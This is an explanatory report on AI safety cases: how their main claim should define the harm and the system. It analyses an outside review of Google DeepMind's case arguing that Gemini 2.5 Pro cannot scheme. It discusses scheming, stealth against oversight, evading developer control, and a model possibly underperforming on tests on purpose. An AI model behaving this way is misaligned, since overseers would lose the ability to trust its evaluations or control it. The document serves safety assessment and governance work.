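# Defining severe harm and the assured system in AI safety cases

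## What is a safety case, and what must its main claim specify?

A safety case is a document in which the people responsible for a system argue, step by step and from evidence, that it is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, military aircraft, railways and oil platforms, usually before a decision such as whether to build, license or start operating the system. Since 2024, researchers have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

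Everything else in a safety case exists to support its main claim. If that claim is only "the model is safe to deploy", nobody could show it to be false. If a critic points to some harm, the developer can reply that the claim never covered that kind of harm. If the critic shows that the model becomes dangerous once it has a certain tool, the developer can reply that the tool is not part of the model. To be testable, the claim must specify which harm it rules out and which system it covers.

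### Where the practice came from

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces their spread to other industries, mostly after disasters: offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham accident, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Britain's Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for all the equipment it acquires, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). A UK defence standard describes the safety case as justifying that a system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment", which rules out a claim of safety in general.

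Before safety cases, an operator mostly had to show that a design followed the regulator's rules. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal, and the operator chooses how to meet it and argues that the chosen means succeed. Habli and colleagues reason that developers know their own systems best and that fixed rules fall behind in a fast-changing industry. That describes AI fairly well. But the wording of the goal also matters more under this approach, because inspectors have no rulebook to check the design against if the goal is loosely worded.

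Safety cases can also go wrong in the older industries. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, the official review warned that the safety case could become a paper exercise. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that there is no robust evidence that it works as a way of regulating, and that industries adopted it because it looked sensible. Buhl and colleagues add that practitioners mostly consider it effective, which is only limited support.

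### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide to a common notation for safety cases, defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. One of its examples is "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation". This simple claim specifies a system and a phase of its operation, but "adequately safe" still needs to be defined.

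*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which proposes a way to make safety cases more rigorous, describes each case as a tree with the main claim at the top. Argument steps break each claim into subclaims, and the lowest subclaims rest on evidence, meaning observations or experiments. In the paper's running example, the parent claim is that a testing process is sound. Its three subclaims are that the means of judging test results is sound, that the test procedure is sound, and that the tested software is the actual software. Testing might still fail in some fourth way, so the argument also needs a "side claim", with its own evidence, that the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to work like this eventually, so that if the subclaims are true, the parent claim must be true.

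Evidence needs more than a loose fit with its claim. It has to discriminate between the claim and its negation. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend thinking with, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares how likely the evidence e would be if the claim C were true and if it were false:

(P(e | C) − P(e | not C)) / (P(e | C) + P(e | not C))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe system passes some test nine times in ten and an unsafe one passes it three times in ten. A pass then scores (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. If both pass nine times in ten, the score is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually want people to compute these values. The measure is useful because it makes people ask whether a result would be less likely if the system were unsafe. In their example, an engineer offers evidence that the method for judging tests worked well on the previous version of the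 system. The requirements have since changed a little, and the old results give no information about the changed ones, so without further information the evidence has no value as support.

That is an example of a defeater, a reason for doubt that would undermine a claim or a step in the argument if left unanswered. With an *undercutting* defeater, the claim may still be true, but the evidence for it is inadequate because there is too little of it or it concerns something else. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way of recording such doubts, gives a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the claim as one example.

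Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, apply the rule that until the team has settled a defeater one way or the other, the claim it affects and every claim above it, including the main one, count as unsupported. If the doubt turns out to be right, the team may have to modify the system or take it offline. Some doubt will always remain, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept this if the safety case's authors know about the doubt, have examined it and have made a conscious decision about it.

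### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between several terms that people often use interchangeably. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft standards, defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and a *hazardous event* is an event that can cause harm. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Safety* is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what counts as tolerable depends on the current values of society. A system can therefore be safe under this definition and still carry some risk, but calling it safe requires first deciding which harms to consider and how much risk of each is tolerable.

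Suppose a hospital gives an AI coding agent the credentials to its patient database. The agent's power to delete records is a hazard, and a deletion is a hazardous event. Harm occurs if a patient then gets the wrong drug because a doctor could not see the record. The risk depends on how likely that harm is and how severe it would be.

The hazard in this example arises in the deployed system, which is the model together with the software, tools, memory, permissions, safeguards and people around it in real use. The trained model doesn't include the credentials. On its own, it only takes a prompt and returns an output, so it can't delete a database. Two teams could therefore examine the same model, include different components in "the system", and produce different lists of hazards that are both correct.

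### Filling in the main claim

The ISO/IEC guide advises against using "safe" as an adjective where it adds no information. It recommends naming the objective instead: "protective helmet" for "safety helmet", "slip resistant floor-covering" for "safe floor-covering". Bloomfield and Rushby have a name for a similar move within an argument, *concretion*, the step that replaces an abstract term in a claim with a precise one. For an AI system, a main claim that has gone through this treatment has the general form:

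*System S, used in environment E during period T, causes harm H with probability at most p, and the developer holds this with confidence c.*

The claim "The model is safe to deploy" fills none of the six slots. To see what filling them involves, suppose the model is a coding assistant that its developer wants to use in-house.

**S, the system.** "The model" is too vague, since it might mean the trained network alone. For the coding assistant, a better entry would be version 3 of the model, running inside the company's coding software with access to a command line, plus an automatic monitor and the two employees who review what the monitor flags. The entry should also specify whether S is one running copy or all of them, because a risk estimate for one copy can't substitute for an estimate for all of them. If each of n copies had an independent probability q of causing the harm, the probability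 that at least one does so would be 1 − (1 − q)^n. For a million copies, each with a one-in-a-billion probability, that is about 0.1%. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula but rejects it as too crude, partly because a developer who catches one failed attempt will tighten the controls on the other copies.

**E, the environment,** specifies what "to deploy" means. Here it means use by 500 of the company's own engineers on internal code. In another safety case, it could mean releasing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, or selling access over the internet.

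The period, **T**, can be a fixed length, such as six months, or the developer can tie it to changes in the system. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in scaffolding (software that assembles a model's prompts and calls it repeatedly to do longer tasks). Once the improvements exceed the buffer, the developer has to write a new case.

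**H, the harm,** replaces most of what "safe" meant. If H is a single incident that kills 1,000 or more people, the claim offers no assurance about an incident that kills 200, or one that ruins a bank and kills nobody. The claim must also define "causes", since many AI-related disasters would also involve a person with bad intentions. Clymer and colleagues count a system as causing a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of AI systems that belong to it or originate from it. This definition includes human misuse, so a developer who wants to exclude misuse must say so in the claim.

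**p, the probability.** Engineers in other fields routinely give this a number. For example, a summary of Assurance 2.0 from SRI, the research institute where Rushby works, uses a probability of failure on demand below 10^-4 (one in ten thousand). The claim should also state whether p is the probability per year or over the whole period T.

**The confidence, c,** describes how well the argument supports p, the figure for how often the system would cause the harm. Suppose a system runs for 1,000 years in total (a thousand copies for one year each, for instance) without an incident, and incidents are independent. That record supports a yearly rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, or below 0.46% with 99% confidence. For the same record, a higher c therefore requires a weaker claim about p.

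The same arithmetic shows why a safety case needs an argument. To establish with 95% confidence that the yearly probability is below one in ten million, a developer relying only on its track record would need about 30 million years without an incident, which no developer will have. The support has to come from reasoning about what the system can do, what restrains it and what would have to go wrong for harm to occur, so c becomes largely a matter of judgement about that reasoning.

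### What the first frontier AI papers already asked for

The two papers that did most to bring safety cases to frontier AI, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, both appeared in 2024. Together, they already required the main claim to fill every slot.

Clymer and colleagues lay out a safety case in six steps. The first is to define the "AI macrosystem" and the deployment decision. The macrosystem is the collection of AI models, other software and humans needed for the AI to function safely. Their example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for changing the scope of deployment. A deployment decision might be to give 1,000 beta users access through a chat console. The second step is to specify unacceptable outcomes by breaking down the abstract claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe"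 into concrete claims, such as that the model's weights will not leave the company's servers. Assumptions about the setting and estimates of risk come after these two steps.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: its *scope* (the conditions under which it holds), *objectives* (what the system must achieve to count as safe enough), *arguments* that the system achieves them, and *evidence* for those arguments. They insist that objectives concern outcomes, so following a design standard or running the best available tests does not count as an objective. S, E and T belong to the scope, and H and p belong to the objectives.

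| Slot | Clymer and colleagues | Buhl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| S | AI models, other software and humans | Architecture, training process, safeguards |
| E | Users, online services and infrastructure that the system interacts with | Deployment context, such as who has access and how |
| T | Deployment window | Temporal scope, for example two years |
| H | For example, billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths | For example, an event with at least 1,000 deaths |
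| p | Below a threshold, for example 0.1% over the window | For example, below 10^-7 a year |
| c | No separate entry; doubts about individual claims feed into the risk estimate | The developer's level of confidence in each claim and in the whole |

The papers present the numbers in the table as illustrations. The yearly 10^-7 comes from a sketch that Buhl and colleagues expressly do not put forward as sufficient, even for near-term systems, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a standard. If the deployment window is one year, the two examples differ by a factor of ten thousand (0.1% versus 10^-7) for harms of roughly similar size. Buhl and colleagues also define catastrophic risk in terms of tens of thousands of lives lost, which is at least ten times the threshold in their own sample objective. Either threshold is acceptable, but a reader could not tell from the word "catastrophic" alone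 which one applied.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, think that both papers use the term "safety case" but adopt too little of the practice behind it. Their main complaint is that frontier AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the argument. They also question the threshold for catastrophe. Training a model towards the wrong goal is a well-known hazard, and they ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only once it threatens billions of dollars in damage, and who decides.

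On the first half of that question, the ISO/IEC vocabulary defines a hazard as a *potential* source of harm, so the wrong goal is a hazard at any scale. A severity threshold classifies the harms that might follow, not the hazards. The second half, who sets the threshold, remains open. However, the critics and the papers they criticise largely agree on where to begin. Feakins and colleagues write that safety management always starts by scoping the system and its context and identifying hazards and risks.

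### Why the harm and the system come first

A developer can leave some slots in the main claim imprecise, at least for now. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use broad, qualitative objectives, or stand-ins such as capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires further safeguards). If p is given only as "very unlikely", reviewers can still debate whether the evidence supports it. Tightening p from one in a million to one in ten million requires more, and perhaps better, evidence, but much of the argument tree can stay the same.

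Changing H changes the argument tree. If H is an incident with 1,000 deaths, the developer lists the ways the coding assistant could cause one, and the argument needs a side claim that the list is complete. If H also includes a financial loss of a billion dollars, a corrupted update to a payment system belongs on the list even if it kills nobody, so the old side claim is false. If H is undefined, the side claim is neither true nor false, and testing can't help because nobody can say which outcomes to test for.

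S matters in the same way at the other end of the tree, where the evidence is. Bloomfield and Rushby's subclaim that the tested software is the actual software can't be checked until someone has specified the actual software. The environment and the period also depend on S, because they are where S runs and for how long. In the six steps of Clymer and colleagues, the fourth is to break the macrosystem into subsystems, and the last two are to estimate the chance that these subsystems, singly or together, produce an unacceptable outcome. These later steps depend on the first two, which define the macrosystem and the unacceptable outcomes.

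Reviewers need the two definitions even more than authors do. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, and "the model is safe to deploy" has no clear negation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) examines a published case that defined neither H nor S. It concludes that external review is impossible without a full definition of the property that the case claims for the system, so the reviewers adopted their own definition of severe harm.

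## What did outside reviewers find missing from Google DeepMind's safety case?

In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the company's most advanced model. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The safety case is part of a paper by Phuong and colleagues, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which also reports the tests behind it. In April 2026, outside reviewers published their review of the safety case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

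### The claim and its two branches

The main claim of the 2025 case is that "AI model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm", even if the model were misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. Phuong and colleagues support the claim with an inability argument. They argue that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause severe harm, whatever its goals. The reviewers see an advantage in this approach because the developer avoids the harder problem of proving that the model has the right goals.

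The argument concerns two abilities. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a public summary of the model's properties and test results, defines *stealth* as the ability to get around basic oversight. It defines *situational awareness* as the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs. In outline, the argument is:

1. To cause severe harm in deployment Y, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
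2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.
3. Therefore, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in deployment Y.

Phuong and colleagues support the stealth half of step 1 by comparing the model with human staff. They argue that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under comparable oversight would need to be as skilled as those employees to succeed. They cite earlier research on misaligned AI for the other half. Step 2 rests on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

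The logic is valid. If step 1 is true, the developer only has to show that the model lacks one of the two abilities. But the reviewers doubt step 1. A model with poor situational awareness doesn't need to work out the details of its setting if its instructions already include them. If a model could cause severe harm with only one of the abilities, the developer would have to show that it lacks both, and the reviewers recommend rebuilding the argument in that form. How much information and access a model is given depends on what X and Y stand for.

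### How the reviewers worked

Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. Most of the authors belonged to Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, which Ulster University describes as a 12-week programme where participants build knowledge and skills by doing policy research in small teams. Some of the reviewers had never worked on safety cases before, but Robin Bloomfield, one of the authors, had co-written Assurance 2.0, the method the team applied.

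The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind. The company clarified what it meant by the main claim before the project began, and it was able to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from published documents.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that they wouldn't influence each other. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They took this approach from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, because people who write safety cases tend to look for support for them. They then split the work of checking the scope, searching every claim for defeaters and assessing the test results. They also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the case does not justify its conclusion.

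Many of the problems that the reviewers later worked out in detail were visible on their first reading. They write that, with closer contact with the developer, they could have quickly rejected the case on those grounds and asked for the missing material before continuing. Instead, they spent part of their time writing substitutes for that material, including a definition of severe harm, a model of the system with eleven components, and an analysis of how the system could do damage.

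### Which harm?

Phuong and colleagues do not specify how bad an outcome has to be to count as severe harm. According to the reviewers, the paper's examples are persuasion, self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself) and offensive cyber operations. These are activities, and each could have trivial or terrible results. The paper also describes three routes to harm (sabotage of code, research and decisions), but these don't set a threshold either. Sabotaged code might delay someone by an afternoon or bring down a payment network. The reviewers would expect a medical safety case to name specific patient outcomes and a car safety case to use a scale of injuries.

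Another Google DeepMind paper from 2025 discusses the term "severe harm" but leaves the threshold for society to decide. The reviewers answer that society has not agreed on one, so the developer should state what scale of harm its safety case covers. They also object that Phuong and colleagues do not justify leaving out harms below that threshold.

To continue the review, the reviewers needed a definition of their own, which they based on two sources. One was New York's RAISE Act, which by their account sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The other was a risk scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. They describe its "severe" level as covering economic damage in the billions of pounds, 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

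The reviewers give two versions of the definition they drew from these sources. In the main text, severe harm means losses above $1 billion, 100–1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. In the appendix, it means more than $1 billion of economic impact, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Read literally, the main text's criterion for deaths excludes an incident with 5,000 deaths, while the appendix's includes it. The upper limit probably comes from the British scale, which presumably has a higher level for more than 1,000 deaths. The appendix must be closer to what the reviewers meant, since a safety case that excluded the deadliest incidents would make no sense. None of their findings depends on the difference, but anyone who borrows the definition should say which version they are using.

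Where the line falls also matters. An incident that killed 60 people and did little economic damage would be catastrophic under the reviewers' account of the New York law, but it would not be severe under their own definition. They also dispute step 1 of the argument with two historical incidents, and one of these, Knight Capital's trading loss of more than $460 million in 2012, falls below their $1 billion line. (The other, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, is above it.)

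### Which system, and deployed where?

The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model X" meant the trained weights alone, an agent (the weights plus scaffolding), or the whole deployed system. They also found no statement of how much the system may do without human approval, what it has access to, how many copies run at once, or what happens to the safety case when the developer updates the model. From the argument itself, they concluded that Phuong and colleagues mostly had in mind the bare model with a layer of human oversight around it.

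The deployment is just as unclear. Phuong and colleagues state that the case applies to "internal deployment", meaning use inside the company and not by customers. The company could be Google DeepMind, a single AI laboratory, or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees by the reviewers' count and runs Search, Android, Chrome and Gmail. The paper discusses threats to AI research and safety work, so the reviewers inferred that Google DeepMind's own staff may use the model. They could not establish which teams would have access, for what tasks or under what supervision.

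With three readings of "AI model X" and two of "internal deployment", the same sentence could express six different claims. The easiest to defend would be about a bare model that answers questions for one laboratory, and the hardest would be about an agent with tools and permission to change the software behind Google's products. The reviewers point out that even under the narrower reading of "internal", an agent that only the laboratory uses could reach Google's other systems if the security barriers between the laboratory and the rest of the company are weaker than those between Google and the internet.

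The choice of reading affects how much evidence the case needs, which safety engineers tie to a system's *criticality*. They judge criticality by the severity of the possible harm, people's exposure to it, and how well someone could control the situation if it started to go wrong. Phuong and colleagues provide no such assessment, so the reviewers made one. Severity is high by definition, since the case is about severe harm. They judged exposure to be substantial even if only the laboratory uses the model, because the laboratory's research affects products used worldwide. Controllability is uncertain because scheming is hard to detect. They concluded that criticality is high, and that a similar profile in the car or aviation industry would trigger the strictest requirements, including numerical risk targets and independent assessment.

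The reviewers' "high" rating for exposure is their most debatable judgement. "Internal deployment" could also mean 20 researchers using the model as a chatbot with no tools, and exposure would then be far lower than in either setting the reviewers considered. They can hardly be blamed for not assessing a deployment that nobody had described, but their rating applies to plausible readings of the term rather than to a known system.

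### A claim broader than its argument

The text of the 2025 paper repeatedly limits its subject to severe harm *via scheming*, but the main claim in its diagram of the argument has no such limit. Read literally, that claim also covers a model that causes severe harm by mistake and a model that a malicious employee misuses. The paper contains no argument about either. The reviewers could not tell whether Phuong and colleagues meant to include mistakes, or human misuse combined with scheming.

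Google DeepMind apparently chose the broad wording on purpose. The reviewers' understanding is that the company assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was misaligned or scheming. But an inability argument is about what the model can't do, and this assumption relies on the people and software around it to stop harm. If the case depends on oversight that much, oversight belongs inside the assured system and the case has to describe it. The reviewers found only an abstract reference to "default oversight", with no account of who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the system down. Their notes from the first reading record confusion about whether the case argues from inability or from control.

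The claim also varies in strength. Phuong and colleagues write in their abstract that the model is "almost certainly incapable" of the harm, but in the diagram that it "could not" cause it. Neither wording gives a probability. The reviewers found no target for how low the risk should be, and write that systems capable of severe harm typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around 10^-9, which no known method can do by testing a system purely from the outside. They don't specify whether that figure is per hour, per year or per use, so it can't serve as a target for Gemini as it stands.

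The reviewers are somewhat less critical of the period of validity. Phuong and colleagues extend the safety case to "immediate successors" within four months, a limit the reviewers consider too informal because no measurable change in the model would trigger a reassessment. They add that the safety case relies on the model lacking situational awareness and the planning ability that underlies stealth, while the developer is working to increase both because they make a model more useful.

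The reviewers' complaint that the wording about misalignment is untestable is less convincing, because that wording states a worst-case assumption, which the developer grants for the sake of argument and doesn't need to test. Elsewhere, the reviewers themselves count it as a strength of the safety case that it doesn't have to prove alignment.

### How far the test results reach

Two members of the team graded how well the test results distinguish each claim from its negation. The five grades were strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, neutral and disconfirmation. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reached the following judgements.

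| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the ability that matters | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| The model performs poorly on the tests | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| The model lacks the ability in the sense the safety case needs | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

Support drops from moderate to weak when the claim moves from the tests to the deployment. A model may fail a test of situational awareness because it handles software tools badly, which shows little about its awareness. It may also underperform deliberately, a possibility that Phuong and colleagues acknowledge but do not rule out. The tests also mostly examined the model by itself, while in deployment other software may supply some of the abilities the model lacks.

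The table also shows that the situational awareness tests are less informative than the stealth tests, although the scores alone make situational awareness look like the stronger branch for the developer. Google reports that the model solved two of the five stealth challenges and two of the eleven situational awareness challenges, and describes its performance as moderate on stealth and poor on situational awareness. The reviewers found that nine of the eleven situational awareness challenges check essentially the same ability, which leaves about three distinct tests. Failing all nine is therefore little more informative than failing one of them several times.

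These gradings are the informed opinions of two people. The reviewers chose not to publish probabilities because they would have been highly subjective and the test results overlap. They report that the exercise was valuable as a discipline but that its outputs were "not directly useful". The pattern in the table is still believable without fine calibration, because the more ambitious claim includes everything in the modest one and adds an assumption about the deployment.

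The test results still support the safety case, but only weakly. The reviewers state that their counter-cases are not meant to show that severe harm will occur, and the review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

### A deployment case or a research paper?

The reviewers based all these criticisms on the standards for a safety case that supports a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether this one ever did. They each listed Google DeepMind's possible reasons for publishing it and arrived at fourteen, including justifying a deployment, encouraging outside feedback and heading off regulation.

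Google's other documents give mixed evidence on whether the company relied on the safety case. In the model card, Google uses the results of the stealth and situational awareness tests to conclude that the model had not reached its capability thresholds for misalignment. From the results across all risk areas, it infers that the model is "unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm". The tests therefore supported a public statement about safety. The card also describes an internal council that reviewed evaluation data and made the release decisions, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the model family, gives a similar account. But the card cites the paper by Phuong and colleagues as the source of the tests, and neither document shows that the council relied on the safety argument based on those tests.

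Google DeepMind's policy makes a formal role for the safety case look even less likely. In the version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* that the reviewers used, the company calls its misalignment thresholds exploratory and illustrative, and attaches no explicit criteria for accepting risk to them. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in September of that year that it reviews safety cases before *external* launches when a model has reached a relevant threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none, and the 2025 case was about internal use, so that policy, which came months after the paper, would not have required a safety case for this model. On balance, the case reads more like a demonstration of how such an argument might work than a document anyone relied on to make a decision.

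If the paper is meant as a research template rather than a finished safety case, some of the criticisms are weaker. A research paper doesn't need a hazard log or a plan for monitoring the system in operation, and the placeholders X and Y are more understandable in a template. The missing definition of severe harm is harder to excuse, because even a template has to show where the definition goes, and because Google used the same undefined term in its public conclusion about the model.

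Otherwise, the reviewers call the argument clearly presented and the tests thoughtful, and they commend Google DeepMind for releasing the tests publicly. They also describe the case as unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses compared with what most developers publish. Of the twenty defeaters they list, they mark ten as doubts that Google DeepMind had already raised, mostly about the strength of oversight and the quality of the tests. The ten they added include the mismatch between the main claim and the argument, and the gap between testing a bare model and deploying a larger system. They fault Google DeepMind mainly for leaving its own doubts open, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it is acceptable.

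The reviewers also say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to Google DeepMind. The material is missing from what the company published, but its internal files may include a description of the system, a risk assessment and an oversight plan. The reviewers allow for this and recommend that developers who withhold such material at least say that it exists and what part it plays in the argument.

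Bloomfield's double role also calls for some caution, since he helped write both Assurance 2.0 and the guidance on claims, arguments and evidence that the reviewers used to judge the case. A complaint that the case departs from this guidance, for example by attaching evidence directly to a claim without an argument, will matter most to readers who already accept the method. The complaints about the harm and the system don't depend on the method, because anyone who tried to work out what would prove the main claim false would find the same two gaps.

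Google DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly. The reviewers thank Mary Phuong for clarifying the main claim, but they do not report what the company thought of their draft. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out on 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, so it cannot be a response to the published review. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says that the company combined its treatment of misalignment and AI research and development, and added a governance section and a glossary. It also says that the company still relies on its internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

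## How do laws and developers define severe harm?

Under the US military's safety standard, an accident that could kill one person is catastrophic. US state laws on AI set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and Buhl and colleagues, in their research on safety cases, set it at tens of thousands of deaths. A developer who needs to define the harm in a main claim could borrow any of these thresholds, but they were set for different purposes and may not suit the developer's.

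### Three state laws with one definition

California enacted SB 53, the first of the state laws, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text. The law defines "catastrophic risk", and a risk must meet four conditions to count as one:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm. (A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.)
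3. A single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property damage or losses above $1 billion.
4. In that incident, the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

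The law also excludes information that the public can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). It excludes lawful activities of the federal government too, as well as harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares, however large, does not count as property damage.

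New York's law has the same conditions and exclusions, but many accounts of it give an outdated casualty figure. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "critical harm", which the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025) describes as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. An amending bill, A9449, repealed that text, and the wording in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is now "more than fifty people". The governor has signed the amendment, according to the New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's figure also fell, from more than 100 people in a draft that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed.

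The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, 2026) repeats the definition almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers will operate their most advanced models there as well as everywhere else.

Summaries can also get the structure of the definition wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty threshold and the three routes to harm as if each were enough. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets the threshold and involves one of those routes. If a model gave expert help with a nerve agent that could injure at most ten people, the risk would not be catastrophic, nor would a risk of 200 deaths by an unlisted route.

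### What each line is for

The state definitions trigger duties to plan and disclose. A large developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and how it responds if they could. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months by default. A developer that doesn't publish a framework, or doesn't follow its own, faces a fine of up to $1 million in California. In New York and Illinois, the maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

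None of the three laws gives a probability above which a catastrophic risk becomes unacceptable. A developer could use the legal definition as the harm in a main claim, but its own framework would have to set the tolerable probability. Leaving this judgement to developers makes a fairly low legal threshold for harm easier to defend, because the immediate consequence of crossing it is more analysis and paperwork.

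Anthropic's draft federal bill, which the company presented to lawmakers in October 2026, would attach a much heavier consequence to a similar threshold. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a republished Bloomberg story based on reporting by Politico, the government could block the release of a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damages. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI that escapes human control. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are missing from that list, though the news summary may have shortened it. The state laws don't require the risk to be imminent, but the condition makes sense in a power to block releases, because a government that could block any model with a foreseeable risk of 51 injuries would have very wide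 discretion.

Developers' own policies use severe harm to decide when a model needs more safeguards. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, defines it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI works out how a model could lead to such harm and sets thresholds for the abilities involved, rather than testing models against the definition directly. The framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical", which are quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. A model at the "High" level could significantly increase existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" level could open up a new way of causing severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI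 requires safeguards during development as well.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. The thresholds that METR quotes from version 2.2 describe only abilities, such as significantly helping someone with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic has since replaced both versions, so they are evidence of its past position, not its current one.

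Google DeepMind's thresholds also depend on severe harm, but the company gives no figure for it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* quotes its 2025 definition, "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Under version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the first threshold for weapons of mass destruction if its help results in additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people adds 50 expected deaths. DeepMind's phrase could mean that the expected number itself must be severe, or that the attack must be severe and the model must make it somewhat more likely. A model reaches the threshold much sooner on the second reading.

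The European Union's AI Act defines *systemic risk* without a casualty figure. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories define their own tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached.

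Buhl and colleagues defined catastrophic risk only to say which risks their paper covered. The definition imposes no obligations or penalties on anyone, which may be why it includes something as hard to measure as significant disruption to the social and political order.

| Definition | People | Money | Single incident? | Causal standard | Routes to harm | Exclusions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
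| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes | "Materially contribute" | Weapons of mass destruction; unsupervised cyberattack or listed crimes; evading control | Public information; lawful federal activity; combined harm without material contribution; share values | "Foreseeable and material"; no number |
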